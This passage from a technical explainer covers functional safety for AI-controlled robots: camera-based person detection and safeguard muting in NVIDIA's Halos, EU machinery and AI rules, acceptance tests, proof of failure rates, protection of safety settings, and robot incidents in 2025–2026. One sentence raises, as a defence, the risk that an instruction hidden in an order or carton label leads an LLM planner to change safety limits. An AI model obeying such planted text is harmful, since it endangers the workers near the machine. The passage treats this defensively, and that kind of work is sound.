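A network that triggers the stop is at level A1, so its technology class is decisive. A large image network is in Class II or III, depending on whether the maker's additional tests and data reviews are convincing, so two assessors could classify it differently.

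ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to follow TR 5469. It is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements, and Part 1 is titled "Requirements". Part 2 provides guidance on methods and architectures, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The series applies to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, and BSI says it also considers how security threats can affect safety.

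Part 3 contains examples of application. According to ISO/IEC, it was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, and in June NVIDIA described the series as upcoming. NVIDIA has a leading role in drafting these rules, which its own products will have to meet. Until the series is published, a maker can cite TR 5469 as guidance, but a claim to meet TR 5469 is not equivalent to a certificate to ISO 13849-1.

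### From camera to stop signal in NVIDIA's Halos

NVIDIA (2026) announced a safety system called Halos for Robotics on 22 June. One part of it, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, is an open-source template for monitoring robots with cameras mounted on the building. Such cameras can see over a stack of cartons that blocks a robot's own sensors.

A trained perception model first detects people and vehicles, tracks them across cameras, and outputs their position, speed and direction. Software then turns these outputs into events, such as a person entering a region or a forklift crossing a virtual line. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the safety software uses a perception feed but doesn't include one. The recommended perception software comes separately, so evidence about the safety software alone doesn't cover the part that recognises people.

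NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes a second program that checks whether the camera images are still usable. The program first learns how each camera's image normally looks, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. Staff must repeat this step whenever the camera's mounting or the scene changes. During operation, the program flags a blocked lens, condensation or an image outside the learned range. The system then falls back on the robot's onboard safeguards until the image recovers.

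Next, the event integrator combines reports from several cameras. It forwards only events above a confidence threshold and uses timestamps to discard those that arrive late. These checks make sense for a report that the area is clear, but they could be dangerous for a report that someone has entered. If the software discards that report because it is late or only one camera saw the person, the robot continues as if nobody were there. Developers can customise this logic, and they should require high confidence for "clear" and much less for "person present". They should also treat a gap in fresh reports as if someone had entered.

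The final step runs on the Functional Safety Island, a set of processors on the same chip with its own power supply and clocks, isolated from the processors that run AI models. A state machine, which has a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, can stop the robot, change its speed or mute its onboard safeguards. Because it contains no trained model, engineers can review every rule. But if the network fails to detect a worker, the state machine will apply its rules as if the area were empty.

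### Muting a forklift's own safeguards

Muting means deliberately and temporarily suspending a safety function under defined conditions. NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. Cameras watch the loading area and a virtual line across the trailer's entrance. When the forklift is inside the trailer and no worker is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own safeguards so the forklift can work at full speed. If a worker enters the area or a camera image deteriorates, the system reactivates the safeguards.

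Reactivation takes time. Suppose 0.5 s pass between a worker's first step into the area and the moment the onboard scanner is active again. The scanner and electronics need another 0.15 s, and the forklift takes 1.0 s to stop from 1.5 m/s. In that time the worker and the forklift together cover

$$\underbrace{1.6 \times 1.65}_{\text{worker}} + \underbrace{1.5 \times 0.65 + 0.75}_{\text{forklift}} \approx 4.4\ \text{m},$$

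before any allowance for reach or measurement error. The edge of the monitored area must therefore be at least that far from the nearest point the forklift can reach while its safeguards are off. The half-second for the cameras accounts for 1.55 m of this.

A worker already inside the trailer when the forklift arrives may never trigger an entry event. The cameras can also lose sight of someone behind a pallet. The software should count every tracked person as present until a camera detects them leaving, and it should not mute while any part of the trailer is out of view. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes cameras that monitor the trailer's interior and raise an alert when something blocks the view, which addresses part of this problem.

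ISO 13849-1 allows a safeguard to be muted only if other means keep people safe during the muting, and the muting function must not reduce the reliability required of the safeguard. If the network is the only other means, it has to be as reliable as the scanner it replaces. If the network misses a worker, the forklift's scanner might well have detected them, but it can't stop the forklift while it is muted.

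A gate at the loading dock would be easier to certify. A worker checks that the trailer is empty, closes the gate and presses reset. A PL d switch on the gate then permits muting and cancels it as soon as the gate opens. This adds a little time for each trailer, but it relies on a switch instead of a neural network. The cameras could still give an early warning when someone approaches the gate.

### SIL 3 capable, inspected and certified

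NVIDIA's SIL ratings limit how often a hardware fault goes undetected, but they don't measure how often the network misses a person. This matters because NVIDIA describes its safety island as "SIL 3 capable", which can sound like more than the PL d that the packing bench needs. According to NVIDIA's February 2026 safety brief, the hardware and safety-software development processes are compatible with the requirements up to SIL 3. For random hardware failures, the chip as a whole is compatible with SIL 2, and only the safety island reaches SIL 3.

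The trailer-loading example is a "safety concept" that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, has inspected. Inspecting a concept can reveal a missing safeguard or a wrong assumption before anyone builds the system, but it doesn't certify a finished installation. That would require checking the camera positions, the trained model and the measured delays.

| Claim | What it supports | What a buyer still needs |
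|---|---|---|
| SIL 3 capable hardware | Suitable components and development process | Evidence for the complete safety function, including the network |
| Inspected concept | The planned design has had an outside review | Assessment of the finished system |
| Certified product | A stated version performs a stated function at a stated level | A check that the function and settings suit the site |

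In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting NVIDIA's robot computer and its software for certification readiness, and the software was available only in early access. NVIDIA's robotics page describes the platform's hardware as both "safety certifiable" and "certified", so a buyer should ask for the certificate and check which configuration it covers.

NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory that checks how partners have integrated its components. Partners then take the laboratory's report to an outside certification body for the final decision. Agility is following this route with the human-detection system for Digit. The outside body's decision matters because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the success of products built on its platform.

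### Can a certified monitor make up for an uncertified network?

Engineers build reliable safety functions from imperfect parts by adding tests, as in the single-channel circuit whose self-tests raise it from PL c to PL d. Similarly, a certified monitor could check an uncertified network and trigger a stop when the network can't be trusted. A small monitor is far easier to certify than a large network.

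The reasoning holds for a covered lens, a failed light or steam in front of the camera. These problems change the whole image, so a monitor such as NVIDIA's can detect them without having to recognise a person.

A camera health monitor and a confidence threshold don't catch a confident miss, in which a normal-looking image contains a person but the network detects none. If a camera's view covers 20 m by 11 m, a standing person takes up only about 0.4% of the image. Brightness and sharpness are almost the same with or without the person, so the monitor correctly reports that the camera is healthy. The confidence threshold has no effect because the network produced no detection to check.

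Even a good monitor may therefore make only a modest difference. Suppose 70% of the network's misses occur in visibly degraded images and the monitor catches 95% of those. The share of misses that remains is

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.335.$$

A miss rate of one in 10,000 would fall to about one in 30,000, but the packing bench needs one in 30 million. Nobody can know the real proportions without testing the network itself, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary. Demonstrating such low rates by testing alone would take millions of hours.

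A safer design lets the network cancel a stop only if it positively identifies the object detected by the scanner as something harmless, such as an empty cart. If the network recognises nothing, the arm stops, so overlooking the crouching worker is harmless. The network could still make a dangerous error by mistaking a person for a cart or missing someone who is pushing one. These errors may be rarer, but the maker would still have to show how often they occur.

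At the packing bench, the network should only add protection, for example by slowing the arm before a person reaches the warning zone. Moving the carts to another aisle would recover the lost time without making the stop depend on image recognition.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component includes software if the supplier sells it separately. The rules for assessment before sale depend on the type of product. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has authorised.

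| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, or a machine with such a system built in | A notified body, always |
| Other protective device that detects people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards for that product cover all the relevant requirements and the manufacturer follows them; otherwise a notified body |
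| Machine outside the listed categories, such as a typical robot arm | The manufacturer |

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists self-evolving safety components among six categories that require outside assessment. However, its list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale.

Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training and is just as hard to predict afterwards. This is one firm's opinion. The Regulation's wording partly supports a narrower reading, since it refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network doesn't evolve after sale.

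For a detector sold on its own, the answer may make little practical difference. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards for AI are available yet under the Regulation, so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body either way.

Which reading is correct matters much more when a robot maker builds a frozen detector into its own robot. Under the broad reading, a notified body has to assess the detector. Under the narrow reading, the maker could apparently assess everything itself, because the detector is neither self-evolving nor sold independently and the robot isn't in a listed category. Until the authorities settle this, buyers should ask who assessed a built-in detector.

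The Regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. For all machines, the Regulation prohibits changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.

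These requirements also affect muting. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". If a machine has to run with a device disabled, the normal conditions include a control that someone has to keep pressed. An autonomous forklift has no operator to do this, so the builder would have to rely on an alternative in the text, which requires other measures that ensure a safe zone. With camera-based muting, the builder would have to show that the cameras and network can ensure a safe zone.

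### The AI Act and its 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally covered the same detectors, so a manufacturer could have faced two sets of technical rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, removes most of this overlap by moving machinery to a part of the Act where most requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly.

The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The rules on training data could be particularly useful for person detection, where the data takes the place of a specification.

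Between January 2027 and the date the new requirements apply, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements without this additional detail. If harmonised standards for high-risk AI become available under the AI Act first, following them will give a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems. EUROGIP cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

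The meaning of "self-evolving" may also affect whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI safety component in a machine is high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment. If a frozen, built-in detector does not trigger that assessment, the high-risk requirements might not apply to it either.

The 2026 amendments also revise the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as well as those whose failure endangers them. According to an introductory recital, systems meant solely for automation or better performance don't fulfil a safety function. A supplier might therefore describe the trailer cameras as a productivity tool, since their purpose is to speed up loading. The second half of the definition should still cover them, because if they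 miss a worker while the forklift's safeguards are off, that worker is in danger.

That half of the definition could also apply to the packing arm's policy, even though its purpose is to pack boxes. The builder's best counterargument is that certified limits prevent a bad command from causing injury. This is convincing for a collision with a passer-by, but much less so if the policy can make the arm pick up a knife.

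## Testing the safeguards and keeping them valid

Certified limits make a bad command harmless only if they work on the finished bench. Certification doesn't show that a technician mounted the scanner at the right height or entered the right tool length in the safety controller. The builder has to test the scanner and controller on site before people work near the arm, and again after certain changes.

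### Acceptance tests for the packing bench

Stopping tests come first because the size of every zone depends on their results. The pass criteria below use the figures calculated earlier for the packing arm.

| Test | Method | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Trip the scanner while the arm moves at 1.5 m/s, fully stretched, with 3 kg in the gripper; ten stops per pose and direction | The slowest stop takes at most 0.5 s, and the longest covers at most 0.49 m |
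| Contact force | Drive the gripper into a force-measuring device at 0.25 m/s | For a hand, a peak of at most 280 N, and at most 140 N after half a second |
| Zone entry | Push a leg-sized rod into the scanner's field from every side | The tool has slowed to 0.25 m/s when the rod is 1.58 m away, and stands still 0.21 s later |
| Injected faults | Disable one component at a time, then repeat a zone entry | The arm meets the same stopping limits with the fault present |
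| Extreme commands | Replace the policy with a program that sends the worst commands the arm accepts | The arm stays inside its permitted space, and its peak speed is no higher than in the contact test |

For the stopping test, the engineer should trip the scanner instead of pressing the emergency stop button, because the button leaves out the scanner's delay. The engineer has to measure the movement with an external instrument, such as a high-speed camera, since a wrong tool length setting would distort the arm's own measurements. The test should include downward movements, where gravity works against the brakes, and a second round when the brakes are warm. It should use the worst poses that the certified limits allow.

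The contact device contains a spring and a pad that imitate human tissue. In the spring model, force rises in proportion to speed, so if the device measures 400 N at 0.25 m/s, the engineer could next try 0.25 × 280/400 = 0.175 m/s to bring the force down to 280 N. The engineer repeats the measurement wherever the arm could trap a hand, such as against the bench or the rim of the supply tray.

To test zone entry, an engineer can use a dark, matt rod 70 mm thick in place of a leg. The engineer tests with the rod at the aisle, the back of the bench, the gap beside the carton stack and the edge where two scanners' fields meet. A person should walk in only after the test has passed at every location. One tester then stands still inside the zone for a few minutes while a colleague tries to restart the arm, which must not move.

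The injected faults should resemble real ones. To imitate a hung policy, the engineer suspends the process instead of ending it, because a suspended process keeps its connections open and can appear to other software to be running normally. A frozen camera is harder to detect, because the driver may keep resending the last image with a new timestamp, and the policy then continues to issue plausible commands for a scene that no longer exists. Software can catch this by checking for identical images, since sensor noise makes real ones differ slightly. When the network connection to the planner fails, the arm should finish or hold its current action, and should not work through a queue of old instructions when the connection returns. These software reactions are desirable, but the certified stop has to work even if all of them fail.

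The last test needs the software clamp and the safety filter switched off, because otherwise it will show only that those two work. With everyone behind a barrier, the program can send commands for full speed towards the aisle, rapid reversals, joint angles outside the permitted range and speeds in the wrong unit.

This test can expose a problem that the contact test missed. Suppose the certified limit is 0.25 m/s, the program commands an acceleration of 5 m/s², and the drives take 20 ms to respond once the tool exceeds the limit. The tool reaches 0.35 m/s, and the force on a trapped hand in the spring model rises from about 247 N to 345 N. An arm that passed at a steady 0.25 m/s would now fail. The engineer can lower the certified limit to 0.15 m/s or restrict the joints' acceleration in the drives.

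### How many hours would prove a low failure rate

Acceptance tests show that the safeguards work in chosen conditions, but not how rarely they fail. Operating experience can provide that evidence only slowly. By the earlier rule, in which the 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the failure-free hours, Agility's 65,000 hours fall far short of the 3 million needed for 10⁻⁶ per hour. A large fleet could reach that total in 300 days:

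$$500\ \text{robots} \times 20\ \text{h per day} \times 300\ \text{days} = 3\ \text{million hours}.$$

If one failure occurs in that time, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the same fleet must run for 474 days in total without a second failure. Retraining is a bigger obstacle. If the developers replace the policy every week, 500 robots collect only 70,000 hours with each version, little more than Agility's total.

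The hours also have to include situations in which the failure could occur. A robot behind a barrier rarely encounters anyone, so its record contains no missed detections however badly it detects people. Even if a robot had people nearby for 1% of 65,000 hours, only 650 hours would be relevant, and the bound would be 4.6 × 10⁻³ per hour of exposure. Hours behind a barrier still count as evidence about falls, worn joints and failed drives, which can happen with nobody nearby.

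Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) points out that a polished demo reveals nothing about the rare, messy situations that decide whether a robot is safe. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues in the same article that trust should come from a visible process of learning from every failure, in which his company has a commercial interest. That process would probably improve the robot, but each round of learning also produces a new version with no operating record.

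Developers therefore use simulation to create situations that rarely occur in real operation. A thousand simulated benches running at ten times real speed cover 3 million hours in 12.5 days, and the developer can fill those hours with crouching workers, glare and half-hidden hands. The resulting failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If no simulated person ever wears a dark jacket in front of dark cartons, more hours won't reveal whether the monitor misses such a person. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving their absence, and developers need to check its predictions against a sample of real tests.

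The other substitute for hours of testing is a safety case, a structured argument that divides one large claim into parts that a reviewer can challenge separately. For the aisle, the large claim might be "the moving arm does not hit anyone who walks past".

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone who comes near | Certificate and zone-entry tests | A new pallet hides part of the aisle |
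| The arm stops within 0.5 s | Stopping tests | Worn brakes or heavier items |
| The stop function rarely fails | Calculated PFH of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | A bug that both channels share |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Observation of the aisle | Someone runs |

No row depends on how the policy behaves, so the safety argument doesn't need a failure rate for the policy. The argument for a humanoid that must balance to stay safe would have to depend on the policy's behavior. Even a well-organized safety case can be wrong if its writers overlooked a hazard, so someone outside the project should be assigned to find counterexamples.

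### Which changes reopen the risk assessment

A test result is valid for the bench as it stood that day. The table shows what different changes affect.

| Change | What to reassess | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Hazards from what the arm holds or leaves behind; how often workers have to reach in | Tests of the failure detector and other software monitors |
| Prompt, skill list or planner model | The same hazards | Tests of the plan checks |
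| New item in the catalogue | Its weight, length, edges and temperature | Stopping and contact, if it is heavier or longer than anything before |
| Gripper | All hazards of motion and grip | Stopping, contact and extreme commands |
| Layout | Zones, blind spots and places where a hand could get trapped | Zone entry, and contact at the new places |
| Safety settings or safety software | Every function that uses them | The tests for those functions |

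The first two rows are short because the certified limits hold whatever the policy does. Suppose a full assessment takes three working days. Repeating it after each weekly retraining would take 156 days a year. If the motion tests carry over and the remaining checks take half a day per release, the total falls to 26 days. This saving disappears if anyone has sized a zone using the speeds the old policy usually chose.

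Even a careful risk assessment can depend on an assumption about how often the policy causes jams. The hazard table lists a worker's exposure to a restart while clearing a jam as "seldom", which gave PL d. If a new policy jams the bench five times a shift, exposure becomes frequent and the risk graph gives PL e. The builder should track how often people reach into the arm's space and set a frequency that triggers a review.

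Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification", physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the parts the change affects. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. Planned retraining within unchanged limits is less likely to qualify than fitting a stronger gripper.

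This procedure works poorly for robots that keep learning after sale. They have no release to review, so the assessment has to rest on limits outside the network. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a commentary by a US product-liability lawyer, raises the question of which "design" an injured person would be challenging if the network has changed since purchase. A log of which weights were running at what time would at least let investigators reconstruct an accident. Such records will matter more in the EU, where the revised Product Liability Directive makes suppliers of defective software and AI liable without proof of fault. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026).

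### Protecting the safety settings

A certified limit can't be relied on if someone can change it unnoticed. WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025*, a webinar page from a Canadian workplace-safety organisation, lists cybersecurity threat assessments among the main topics of the revised robot standard. The standard addresses attacks that could affect safety. For the packing bench, a threat assessment would identify who could change a speed limit or a zone, how they could do it, and how the change could hurt someone.

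Neither the PFH nor a second channel protects against such a change, just as neither would catch the mistyped speed limit described earlier.

Unauthorized changes to the safety controller's settings are most likely to come through the main computer, since it runs the policy and often has an internet connection. The main computer should be able to read the safety controller's status but not write its settings. The LLM planner should have no password or tool that reaches those settings, in case someone hides an instruction to change them in an order or on a carton label. Changing a limit should require a named person, a physical key switch at the bench and a repeat of the relevant test.

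Safety controllers commonly display a checksum, a short number calculated from all the settings. Staff can check for accidental changes at the start of a shift by comparing the checksum with the one in the acceptance record. A skilled attacker may be able to choose settings that match a simple checksum, so software updates also need a cryptographic signature.

Remote updates to the policy are less critical but still need rules. The arm should be at a monitored standstill during the update, and one bench should run the new version first so that an error doesn't reach every machine at once. The Legal 500 cites Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after a software fault made vehicles ignore road-closure signs.

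Applying a security patch to certified software can require a new assessment, but leaving the software unpatched keeps a known weakness open. Keeping the safety controller off the general network reduces how often urgent patches are needed. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. The machine must collect evidence of interventions and keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

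In September 2025, security researchers disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including some humanoids, that let anyone within radio range run commands with full administrator rights. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* cites it as an example of how a software weakness can become a physical danger. An attacker could even cause harm by sending a legged robot a false stop command, because the robot may fall on someone.

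Commands can also come from remote operators. According to Mondaq, 1X's home robot NEO works on its own only 60–70% of the time, and a person wearing a VR headset helps with the rest. The safety limits should apply to the operator's commands exactly as they do to the policy's.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most publicised incidents involve humanoids performing for an audience, and it is rarely clear whether a trained network generated the movement. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* notes that most impressive displays are pre-programmed or remotely operated. The safeguards missing from these incidents still matter, because a learned policy could produce the same movements.

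In two of the incidents, a robot hit a child standing within its reach. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* reports that on 21 March 2026, a Unitree robot swinging its arms at a show in Shaanxi, China, hit a boy in the face. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes what appears to be the same performance, in which a 35 kg G1 turned unexpectedly towards the front row. In June, a video showed a G1 kicking a child in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. The child wasn't seriously hurt, but the mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. The reports mention neither a barrier nor an automatic stop for when people came too close. Either would have protected the children better than attentive staff could, since a kick takes a fraction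 of a second.

At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May, a robot tripped and then made kicking movements near the performers. A tilt sensor that cuts the power would suit this case, because cutting the power can't make a robot fall when it is already on the ground.

Other incidents show weaknesses in the means of stopping a robot. In a demonstration reported on 17 September 2026, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its developer's hand without hurting him, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, the kick left him with none. A control that the operator has to keep squeezed would have triggered a stop when it left his hand. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a humanoid made kicking movements at a customer who had pushed it, and Infobae reports that two employees had to hold it still. Adevărul lists programming,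 contact sensors and remote control as possible explanations.

A zone based on the robot's reach doesn't protect people from flying objects. At the IROS robotics conference in 2026, a G1 kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area for unknown reasons. On 22 October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg during a side flip in Hangzhou. Spectators at such displays need a screen or much more distance.

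Stopping a robot doesn't prevent every kind of harm either. In March 2026, a woman in Macau needed hospital treatment after she noticed a humanoid robot behind her, although it never touched her. According to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’*, the person in charge of the education centre that owned the robot said it was running on programmed instructions and remote supervision and had been waiting behind her. A sound or light that alerted her to the robot earlier might have helped.

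The more serious reported injuries involve wheeled robots, and the available accounts don't establish that learned control caused them. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that a young child suffered second-degree burns after colliding with a restaurant robot carrying hot soup. Carrying the soup in a closed compartment would limit spills, whatever caused the collision.

A 73-year-old parking attendant in Arizona is suing the delivery-robot company Starship Technologies, alleging that a robot turned round, knocked her down and moved towards her again while she lay on the ground. Gazeta.ru's *Женщина подала в суд после того, как ее сбил робот-доставщик* (2026) reports that police noted a cut about 10 cm long on her arm, and that her representatives also allege a spinal fracture. If her account is correct, the robot lacked a rule that keeps it stopped after a collision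 until a person releases it. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) adds that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company over another alleged collision.

The most detailed allegations about missing safeguards come from Robert Gruendel, formerly the lead product safety engineer at Figure. He filed a complaint in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, Gruendel alleges that:

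- the Figure 02 humanoid produced more than 20 times the force of the human pain threshold in impact tests;
- a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, left a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missed an employee;
- employees stood near robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops;
- the company dropped a certification of the emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

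Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will disprove his claims in court, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. If the allegations are true, the failures were in basic machinery safety, and a better policy would not have made up for them.

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal, for a 2026 report carried by Mint, that they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously injured or killed. The humanoid incidents described here, up to Infobae's November round-up, don't contradict that. But makers may not hear about every incident, and Gruendel alleges that Figure had no incident-reporting system when he joined. Buyers should ask how a maker collects reports of injuries and near misses, and how many hours its robots have spent among people.
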